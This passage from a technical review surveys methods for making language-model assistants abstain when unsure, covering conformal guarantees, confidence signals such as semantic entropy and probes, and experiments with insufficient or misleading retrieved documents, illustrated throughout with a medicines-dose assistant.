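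Their alternative uses calibration to decide which whole responses the model may give. The system rejects responses whose combined score is too low and can abstain if none remain. On biographies and maths problems, this gave more useful responses than filtering did with the same guarantee. Abstentions again count as successes, so the limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer.

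Claims on some subjects need a stricter cut-off than others. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate the cut-off each prompt will need, and rescales the scores accordingly. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) instead proves a separate guarantee for each group of prompts. Each guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are, but fewer claims pass the cut-off when the scores are poor.

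### Methods built for retrieval

When an assistant can retrieve documents, the operator can set one cut-off for answers from memory and another for answers from documents, as in *BalanceRAG* (2026). The assistant first answers from memory and releases the answer if it scores high enough. Otherwise it retrieves documents and answers again, and it abstains if the new answer falls below the second cut-off. The system limits selective risk by testing pairs of cut-offs together, using a version of the sequential tests from *Learn then Test*.

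With an error limit of 15%, four small models had error rates between 11.6% and 14.0%. Coverage ranged from 77% for Llama 3.2 3B to almost 100% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The operator can also cap how often the assistant retrieves documents. When Qwen 2.5 3B could use retrieved documents for at most half of the questions, its coverage fell from 95% to 86%. A 15% limit is far too loose for questions about doses, and tightening it would reduce coverage.

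In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman (2026) tested claim filtering on systems that decide whether to search again. With both GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B, stricter targets increased the share of responses supported by evidence, but they also removed more claims and left more responses empty.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested the effect of misleading material by setting cut-offs on ordinary responses, then replacing some of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones written by another model. The share of fully factual responses fell sharply, to below the target. Setting a very high target removed more of the false claims but also many true ones.

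The experiment changed the responses directly, not the documents, so it doesn't show how often a misleading document would have this effect. But the method failed because the labelled sample contained few convincing falsehoods, so the test responses were no longer exchangeable with it, and this reason applies to documents too. If the library fills up with wrong leaflets after the operator has set the cut-off, the guarantee no longer holds, and the method gives no warning.

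### How often a target is within reach

Kotte tested how often these methods can certify anything for language models. The study covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six confidence scores. The tasks were answering questions, classifying text, finding names in it and extracting data into a fixed format. Each combination of model, dataset, score and target counted as one case, for a total of 716. Cut-offs had to pass a fixed-sequence test with 90% confidence.

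For strict targets, with error rates of up to 20%, the simplest test certified 51 of the 716 cases, a test that accounts for how much the losses vary certified 72, and the best method certified 80 (11%). The best method works like a series of bets that each answer will have a loss below the limit, starting with a stake of 1. If the true error rate is above the limit, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 10 is at most one in ten. The method certifies a cut-off when its stake reaches 10.

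In the main run, none of the certified cut-offs exceeded its target error rate on the test questions. Over five runs, each test had one failure in at least 261 certified cases.

Certification mostly failed because the models were wrong too often. With a target error rate of 10%, almost nothing passed on question answering, classification or names. Average base error rates on these tasks were between 42% and 62%, so the minimum abstention rate was also high. On question answering, even a 40% target could be certified in only 13% of cases. Extraction into a fixed format had a base error rate of 3% and met the 10% target without any abstention.

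Cautious statistics explain some of the failures. With 200 released answers and a 10% limit, the simplest test allows two errors, while an exact calculation for right-or-wrong answers allows 14. But Kotte also tried a tighter test, related to the one in *Learn then Test*, which certified 479 cases in the pooled runs, compared with 409 for betting. Combining several confidence scores certified no extra cases, but using more accurate models helped. The models tested were open ones with at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 should pass more often on the same questions.

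### When the questions change

Kotte then set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another, for example going from trivia questions to questions people typed into a search engine. In 14 of 16 such transfers, more than the permitted 10% of answers were wrong. These were severe changes, since the base error rate on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. Splitting datasets by date or source produced a milder change, but the error rate still exceeded the target in 15 of 25 cases.

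One response is to give each group of questions its own guarantee. Salem and colleagues' method finds a cut-off for each group and divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups. The system first applies the cut-off for the question's narrowest group. If that group has no certified cut-off, or the answer doesn't pass, the system tries the next broader group. The method must set each broader cut-off using the questions that the narrower ones left unanswered, because those are harder than average.

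The operator needs labelled questions for every group and must know which group each live question belongs to, but needs no feedback after release. With 25 types of medicines question, a 1% limit and 95% confidence overall, each type needs at least 619 answers without an error, or 15,475 in total. The exact proof also requires a separate part of the sample for each level of grouping. Salem and colleagues mostly ran a version that reuses the same data, for which they prove a weaker bound. A change within a group still breaks the guarantee.

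Another approach is to keep adjusting the cut-off after release. Kotte tested a method that adjusts it after every question, using feedback on the released answers. In the milder test, it reduced failures from 15 of 25 to 1. In the transfers between datasets, it missed the target in 14 of 16 cases at all seven speeds of adjustment. The method aims for a set share of wrong answers among all questions, including those the assistant abstains on, so it can come close to that share even when too many of the released answers are wrong.

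*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that targets selective risk and needs only a thumbs up or down on the answers that users receive. Each reaction provides information about many cut-offs at once. If an answer with a score of 80 was wrong, the assistant would have made the same error with any cut-off of 80 or below. If the assistant abstained at a score of 80, it would also have abstained with any higher cut-off. In tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on questions that changed over time or that an adversary chose, the method controlled selective risk while still answering a reasonable share of the questions.

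The guarantee applies to the long run. Errors beyond the permitted share can grow with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions allow ten times as many excess errors. That may be acceptable for film trivia, but with drug doses, the assistant learns from errors after people have acted on them. A user who can't tell that a dose is wrong may also give the answer a thumbs up.

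Kotte's third option is a monitor that abstains whenever it can't currently certify that the target is met. It violated the target in none of the 16 transfers, and it answered 65–97% of questions on data where the target was achievable. But it requires data on whether the withheld answers would have been right, as well as the answers it gave.

Kotte proves that feedback on released answers alone can't guarantee an error limit at every moment if the questions can change arbitrarily. After a change, the assistant can learn about the new conditions only by releasing an answer, which may be wrong. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing some excess errors along the way.

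A medicines assistant could collect some of the missing feedback from its referrals. When it sends a question to a pharmacist, the operator can compare the pharmacist's reply with the answer the assistant withheld. Someone would still have to check the answers the assistant gives to users.

### Who decides which answers are right

All these methods assume that the labels in the sample are correct. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* for systems that turn a question into a database query. Developers usually mark such a query correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. A wrong query can pass by coincidence. For example, a query for all customers and a query for customers over 18 return the same list if the database contains only customers over 18.

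The study used conformal risk control to limit wrong answers to 10% of all questions. Its 508 questions came from a standard test, and four models each generated 50 candidate queries per question. When Liu and colleagues judged the same answers on several databases instead of one, the measured error rate rose by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points.

Two database experts then judged two models' answers without knowing the automatic verdicts. By the experts' labels, the systems with a nominal 10% error limit answered 20.0% and 17.2% of all questions wrongly.

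The stricter automatic check was also inaccurate. The experts judged 15–18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but only about 37% of those it rejected. Many of the other rejections came from vague questions or faulty reference queries. When the experts agreed with each other about an answer, each automatic check matched their judgment only 74–80% of the time.

A medicines assistant has similar problems if the operator labels answers against an old leaflet or uses another language model to mark them. A larger sample doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistakes. If one in every 20 answers is wrong but marked correct, an operator who aims for 1% errors could certify a cut-off with an actual error rate near 6%. Paying pharmacists to label 500 questions properly may be more useful than collecting 5,000 automatic labels.

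### What a limit means for one question

Even with perfect labels and no change in the questions, a limit on selective risk applies only to the average error rate across the questions answered. An assistant can stay within the limit while giving doubtful answers if enough of its other answers are almost certain to be right. In the earlier example, one in five answers to the hard questions was wrong under a 5% cap.

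*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) also objects that conformal methods do not directly show whether a particular answer is reliable given the evidence behind it. Separate guarantees for each group average over a narrower set of questions, but each group needs hundreds of labelled answers. Nobody can collect 299 past answers to a question being asked for the first time. The chance of error on that question depends on how well the confidence score reflects the evidence for the answer, which the certificate does not establish.

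## Experiments on whether models know when they are wrong

Researchers have several ways to get a confidence score from a language model. They differ in what the operator needs and how much they cost to run.

| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | None |
| Asking whether its answer is true | The model's probabilities, or just its text if it replies with a number | One short call |
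| Asking beforehand whether it can answer | For the best versions, labelled questions and a model the operator can train | One short call or less |
| A stated percentage | Only the model's text | A few words |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Only the model's text | Several more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Classifiers on internal activations | The model's internals and labelled questions | Almost none |

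Companies often withhold the probabilities and internals of their leading models, which leaves their customers with the signals that need only text.

### Token probabilities

The probability a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is tiny for long answers, even accurate ones, so researchers usually average the tokens' log probabilities instead.

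The score depends on the wording as well as the fact. If a model writes "4 g" half the time and "4,000 mg" 45% of the time, neither answer looks reliable, although the model gives the same dose 95% of the time. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to pick a letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's largest model at the time was well calibrated on a wide range of such questions. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made its calibration much worse.

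A method that ranks answers well on one set of questions may not do so on another. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) ranked answers by the gap between the two highest probabilities. When a Qwen model answered only the fifth of the English questions with the widest gaps, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. On the Arabic questions, it fell only from 57% to 35%. The two sets contained different questions, so language may not be the only cause. Even on the English questions, the model's 90% accuracy was below a threshold of 0.95, and it left four in five questions unanswered.

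### Asking whether an answer is true

The operator can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to (A) is called P(True). Kadavath and colleagues found that without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding worked examples improved calibration more than it improved how well P(True) ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer questions.

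Models of every size judged answers more accurately when smaller models had written them. One likely reason is that a model's own wrong answers are already plausible by its own estimates.

### Asking before the model answers

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer ("I know"), from the question alone. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the training target. On new trivia questions, the predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for completing stories to 0.93 for arithmetic, and the predicted probabilities were mostly too low.

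P(IK), the model's estimate of the chance that it knows an answer, also responded to documents, although the training for it had included none. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on trivia questions, and shorter articles raised it more. These articles were genuine, but the researchers also gave the model right and wrong hints for maths problems. Wrong hints produced a lower P(IK) than right ones but still partly fooled the model.

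P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it can answer a question correctly, may mostly measure how hard the question is for any model rather than what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was 46–48% on the questions that only it could answer and 41% on those that only the other could.

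Yang and colleagues returned to this idea in June 2026 with models that choose, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it on. They scored the choices by macro F1, which gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable problems and has a maximum of 1. On maths, Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 with prompting alone and 0.80 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices. Methods that judged finished answers came close without this training, scoring 0.76 using the lowest token probability in a single answer and 0.78 using agreement among five answers. The trained model used less compute, because it decided in about 151 tokens without first writing a solution.

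Training a model to assess itself can also damage the ability it is assessing. Qwen3-4B kept only 13% of its original maths performance when it was trained to copy the correct choices directly, but kept all of it when trained with reinforcement learning.

The standard for "solvable" is too lax for a medicines assistant. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, so a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would meet the standard 67% of the time.

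### Questioning itself first

In the method that *When Should LLMs Abstain?* tested in September 2026, the model first lists the pieces of information that a question requires. It then gives each piece a confidence from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a cut-off. This takes three calls per question. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, tried it on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and five of them also tried it on 300 open questions. With a cut-off of 0.90, the average outcomes per 100 questions were:

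| Questions | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Step-by-step reasoning | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | Self-questioning | 79 | 9 | 12 |
| Open | Step-by-step reasoning | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Open | Self-questioning | 56 | 27 | 17 |

Over all 817 multiple-choice questions, self-questioning removed about 34 wrong answers and 67 right ones for each model. Abstaining at random on as many questions would have removed about 13 wrong answers and 87 right ones, so the models' scores identified errors better than chance. Self-questioning worked far better on the 300 open questions, where it removed about 41 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

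On the open questions, a third of the answers that passed the 0.90 cut-off were wrong, so passing it did not mean an answer was 90% likely to be right.

Without self-questioning, Mistral 7B, a small and fairly old model, and GPT-5.5 both got 89% of the multiple-choice questions right. This odd result suggests that many of the remaining errors come from flawed questions or a flawed answer key, and no confidence score could be expected to predict those errors.

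### Stated percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with other text-only signals on 99 trivia questions. The stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash. Agreement with three further answers had lower AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.765. These figures are rough because the models made only eight and nine errors.

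The confidence a model reports also depends on how the request for it is worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request without changing its meaning, the confidence in 4–9% of the answers crossed an 80% cut-off. An operator who changes the prompt therefore needs to set the cut-off again.

Current models can rank answers well and still be badly overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In the main condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more evenly over the scale.

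The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10% of the problems. It did tend to give higher estimates to the problems it settled. Picking problems by the model's own estimates favours overestimates, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random set. The result also may not apply to questions about doses, which are very different from open problems in geometry.

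*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and calculated their Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

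Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so its percentages helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. But a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model could do fairly well on those by recognising the type of question, whereas a plausible question about a dose contains no such clue.

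Models also tend to use only a few round numbers when stating their confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that stated percentages gave only a dozen or two usable cut-offs, compared with hundreds for a score read from inside the model. One model writing code gave half its answers its highest stated confidence, so no cut-off could select the most reliable tenth. The self-questioning scores had a similar problem, as raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

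### Agreement between repeated answers

Models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. If the answers disagree, at most one of them is right. Comparing only the words would treat "4 g" and "4,000 mg" as a disagreement, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other.

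Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over these groups. In the version that needs only text, if a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose an assistant answers the question about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol ten times. These are some invented results:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 4 g | 0 |
| Seven 4 g, two 3 g, one 6 g | 0.80 |
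| Ten different doses | 2.30 |
| All 6 g | 0 |

In the second row, the sum is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80. The operator sets a cut-off for the entropy, and the assistant abstains when the entropy is above it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks, sampling ten answers per question and giving the models no documents. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internals. It needed labelled questions only to set the cut-off.

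The grouping can go wrong. In one example, the model sometimes gave the year a television service launched and sometimes the full date. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Something similar could happen if some answers gave 4 g and others added that people under 50 kg should take less.

Generating ten answers per question also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, plus the compute to compare them. Later results make this harder to justify. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, agreement between answers was worse for ranking them than the percentages the models stated, which took almost no extra compute. However, those tests used only three extra answers and a simpler measure of agreement.

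### Classifiers on internal activations

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can record these activations on questions with known answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the model's answer is right. Running the trained probe adds almost no computation.

Probes work best on the kind of questions they were trained on. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on two sets of questions and tested them on a third. Both performed poorly overall, possibly because the sets differed in answer format and type of error. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers in six subject areas on five small open models and tested each classifier in all six areas. Different areas involved largely different parts of the network. A probe trained on trivia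 may therefore be of little use for questions about medicines.

### When the model repeats its mistake

Agreement shows how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true. If the training text repeated an outdated dose, or the retrieved leaflet contains a misprint, all ten answers may give the same wrong dose of 6 g. The semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be if all ten were right, so no cut-off can separate the two cases. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors and note that it does not help with systematic ones.

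Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the first. They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from errors that varied, and from errors that the model repeated. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Signal | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
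|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among the signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary and the worst at detecting repeated ones, where it did no better than chance. All the other signals were also less accurate on repeated errors, though the probe's accuracy fell less.

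Repeated errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked, make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between attempts were much rarer in the larger models, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. Meyer and colleagues found repeated errors in recent models too. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same wrong answer in all three extra attempts for two of its eight errors, and DeepSeek Flash did so for four of its nine.

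*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, from March 2026, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. Many of Qwen's trivia answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero. On the biomedical questions, no entropy-based score could get Ministral 8B's error rate down to 15% unless the model answered hardly any questions. A stricter cut-off didn't help, because the remaining errors were among the answers with the lowest entropy.

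Adding a probe to semantic entropy improved the results in most cases, because the probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy. The best single signal depended on the model. On trivia, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.884 vs. 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen (0.844 vs. 0.888). On the medical questions, which were the hardest, adding the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. The probe was hard to calibrate there because the models were so often wrong.

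A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. The last row of the table shows the results of combining the two probes. This method works better for errors that come from training than for those that come from documents, because two models that read the same misprinted leaflet would probably agree on the wrong dose.

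Rewording the question is another way to expose a mistake. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two open models each trivia question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, and also varied the instructions and the degree of randomness. For 62% of the questions that a model initially got wrong, some variation produced the right answer. For another 36%, the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, mostly because the model now expressed doubt at least once.

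The errors that remained were harder to catch. Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed 34% of the persistent errors before the change and 50% of those left after it. Signals from inside the model worked better on them than anything in its text. So letting a model admit doubt removes many errors, but a confidence score then has to deal with those that show the least sign of doubt. (Kim, Gal and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", a word that Farquhar and colleagues use for the arbitrary ones.)

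### Recalibrating on labelled questions

Chow's rule needs probabilities, and most of these scores are not probabilities until the operator corrects them. The usual correction, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the original score:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The operator chooses a and b to fit the new scores to a labelled sample as closely as possible. Temperature scaling is a simpler version with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Kadavath and colleagues used it on models whose probabilities had become too extreme because of further training with human feedback. The same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed this on three tests. On a question with two options, that temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%.

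These corrections don't change the ranking of the answers, as long as a is positive. In the tests by Igoe and colleagues, Platt scaling changed no AUROC by more than 0.003. The third common method, isotonic regression, fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve. It is more flexible but can give neighbouring scores the same value, which loses some of the ranking.

Fitting a separate correction for each type of question works like setting separate cut-offs. It can improve the ranking across types, but not within each type.

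Recalibrating on a small sample can remove most of the miscalibration. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents an estimator that scores other models' answers. Platt scaling on about 100 labelled examples reduced the average gap between its scores and the share of right answers from 27 percentage points to 5. A 5-point gap is still as large as the entire error rate that a threshold of 0.95 allows. A sample of 100 will also contain few errors among the highest scores, where a high-stakes assistant needs the most precision.

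The correction records how often answers with a given score were right in the labelled sample, and that rate can change with the questions. Suppose answers scored at 95% are right 85% of the time for common medicines and 60% for rare ones. A correction fitted on common medicines will lower a 95% score to 85% for both. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on one set of maths questions transferred unevenly to other sets and models. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration often gets worse under distribution shift.

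Documents can cause the same failure. When Liu and colleagues added contradicting passages in the *NOVA* experiments, Llama's stated confidence hardly changed while its accuracy fell sharply. A correction based only on stated confidence would have produced nearly the same probability with or without the added passages.

Recalibrating a confidence score with new labels can correct its probabilities, but it cannot restore a lost ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. *Pinocchio* ranked answers less well in subject areas missing from its training, and recalibration did not fix this. If a score no longer separates right from wrong answers about a new class of drugs, the operator needs a different signal, and the assistant may have to abstain on all such questions until there is one.

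## Experiments that weaken or falsify the retrieved documents

A confidence score that works with good documents may fail with bad ones. To measure this, researchers keep the question fixed, change only the documents and see whether the model still answers. They might ask for the maximum dose of paracetamol three times, once with a leaflet that gives it, once with one that leaves it out and once with one that misprints it. A model that answers every time is not basing its decision to answer on the documents.

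### Sufficient and insufficient documents

In 2024 Joren and colleagues at Google proposed sorting documents by whether they are sufficient to answer the question, instead of whether they are relevant. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions it would have to settle, try to answer them from the documents, and then judge whether the documents were sufficient. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 87% to 97%, and even a few mistakes can leave an assistant with many fewer good answers.

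They also ran five models on the 115 cases, of which 63 had sufficient documents:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 18% | 8% | 73% | 19% |
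| Gemma 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Even with sufficient documents, up to a quarter of responses were wrong, so better search alone would not have made these models safe. With insufficient documents, only GPT-4o was right more often than wrong, and its answers were then worth giving only if L was below 1.5 with c = 0, or below 4 with c = 1.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of Joren's co-authors, reports a better-known result from the same project. Google's Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without documents and to 66.1% with insufficient documents. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the documents, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those where the documents fell short, which may be harder.

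Comparing abstentions on the same questions avoids that problem. Adding documents cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, but GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents often contained the answer.

Joren and colleagues reduced errors by combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, using the regression described earlier. Across Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2–10%. The largest gain was for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA, when it answered only the questions with the highest scores.

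### Documents that nearly answer the question

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models had between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, and each got 300 questions with sufficient documents and 300 with insufficient ones. They still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases. Half of the models are shown here:

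| Model | Answered with sufficient documents | Answered with insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.3% | 48.7% |
| Phi-4 | 81.7% | 40.0% |

The gap between the columns is more informative than either column alone. Qwen3-0.6B answered fewer of the insufficient cases than Zephyr-7B, but mainly because it abstained more often overall. Phi-4 had the widest gap but still answered two in five questions when its documents could not support an answer. Chen and colleagues counted answers whether or not they were correct, so the models may have answered some of these questions correctly from memory.

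### How a scorer can cheat

A separate program could check whether the documents are sufficient before the model answers. Testing such a program is hard because researchers who create insufficient documents can leave clues unrelated to sufficiency.

Suppose the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names him, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. Researchers can delete the second passage, replace it with one about the film's awards, or keep both passages and ask where he was born. Each change leaves the documents without the answer. But a deletion leaves fewer passages, a replacement may share fewer words with the question, and a new question may have telltale wording.

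Chen and colleagues found that such clues can be very strong. On one dataset, the number of passages alone picked out the sufficient side with a score of 0.891, where chance is 0.5. On another, counting the words shared by the question and the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with a score of 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

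They therefore built pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases from the same example and checked which clues remained. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the sufficient side higher, with ties counting half. Adding the same 20 passages to both sides removed the word-overlap clue on HotpotQA, but a classifier that saw only the passages still scored 0.743. The benchmark is better than earlier ones but still has shortcuts.

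The paper's own scorer, RINSE, adds up three signals, each corrected for the number of passages. It checks whether each short stretch of the question has a match in the passages. It runs a small question-answering model to check whether any passage contains an answer. It also feeds the question and the top passages together into a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states that sufficient documents produce.

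RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, while GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model, averaged 0.784 when asked directly whether the documents were sufficient. But GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which tied on 26–57% of pairs, while RINSE gave graded scores. On the dataset where the number of passages was a strong clue, RINSE scored 0.926 and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.813, but on pairs with equal numbers of passages they scored 0.773 and 0.774. On passages that ordinary search methods returned, RINSE led by only 0.813 to 0.800.

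RINSE's clearer advantage is its speed, since it takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. As a gate in front of the 12 models, it lowered the average share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also lowered the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. Randomly blocking enough questions to cause the same drop in sufficient cases would have lowered the share of insufficient cases answered only to about 58%. The gate therefore did better than random blocking, but it still let most of the unsupported answers through.

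Confidence scores did worse than RINSE at detecting missing evidence. On questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised, P(True), semantic entropy and two other methods that depend on a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520. They all used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might do better. But a confidence cut-off is not a reliable way to detect that a document lacks the needed fact.

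### Missing and misleading evidence

In August 2026, Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, giving them five passages per question. In the misleading version, a program replaced the right answer in a genuine passage with a wrong name, date or number of the same type. The other four passages did not contain the answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the false one.

The models were told to abstain if the passages lacked the information. When the answer was missing from the passages, they answered at most 3% of questions. When a passage supported a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were right.

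A model can detect a missing dose by comparing the leaflet with the question, but neither that comparison nor a sufficiency check will reveal a misprinted dose. The model can notice the misprint only by using something outside the leaflet, such as its own memory, another source or the leaflet's date.

The 3% figure seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose models of similar size answered most of the insufficient cases, probably because the two studies removed evidence differently. Setiawan removed every passage that contained the answer, while Chen and colleagues often removed only one of several needed passages, or asked a question very close to one that the passage did answer. Setiawan's models also had to fill in a separate field with "answer" or "abstain", which may have helped them abstain. A medicines assistant will often meet the harder cases that Chen and colleagues tested, such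 as a leaflet for the right drug that gives the dose for adults but not for children.

Setiawan compared five ways of getting the models to abstain. These are averages over the three models and two datasets:

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Told only to use the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% |
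| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Answer compared with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Passages compared with memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Reasoning about sufficiency made little difference, which is expected when the misleading passage is sufficient. In the last two methods, the model first answers from the passages, with instructions to abstain if they lack information, and then answers the same question without them. If the model is confident in its answer from memory, the system abstains when the two answers differ or when a second model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory.

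Both memory checks caught most of the false passages, but they also discarded 49.8% and 31.0% of the questions that the models had answered correctly from good passages. The models answered only 12% of the questions in the misleading test correctly from memory alone, so memory was a poor standard for checking documents. The second check also failed when memory and the false passage gave the same wrong answer. For doses, comparing the leaflet with an independently maintained database would probably work better than comparing it with the model's memory.

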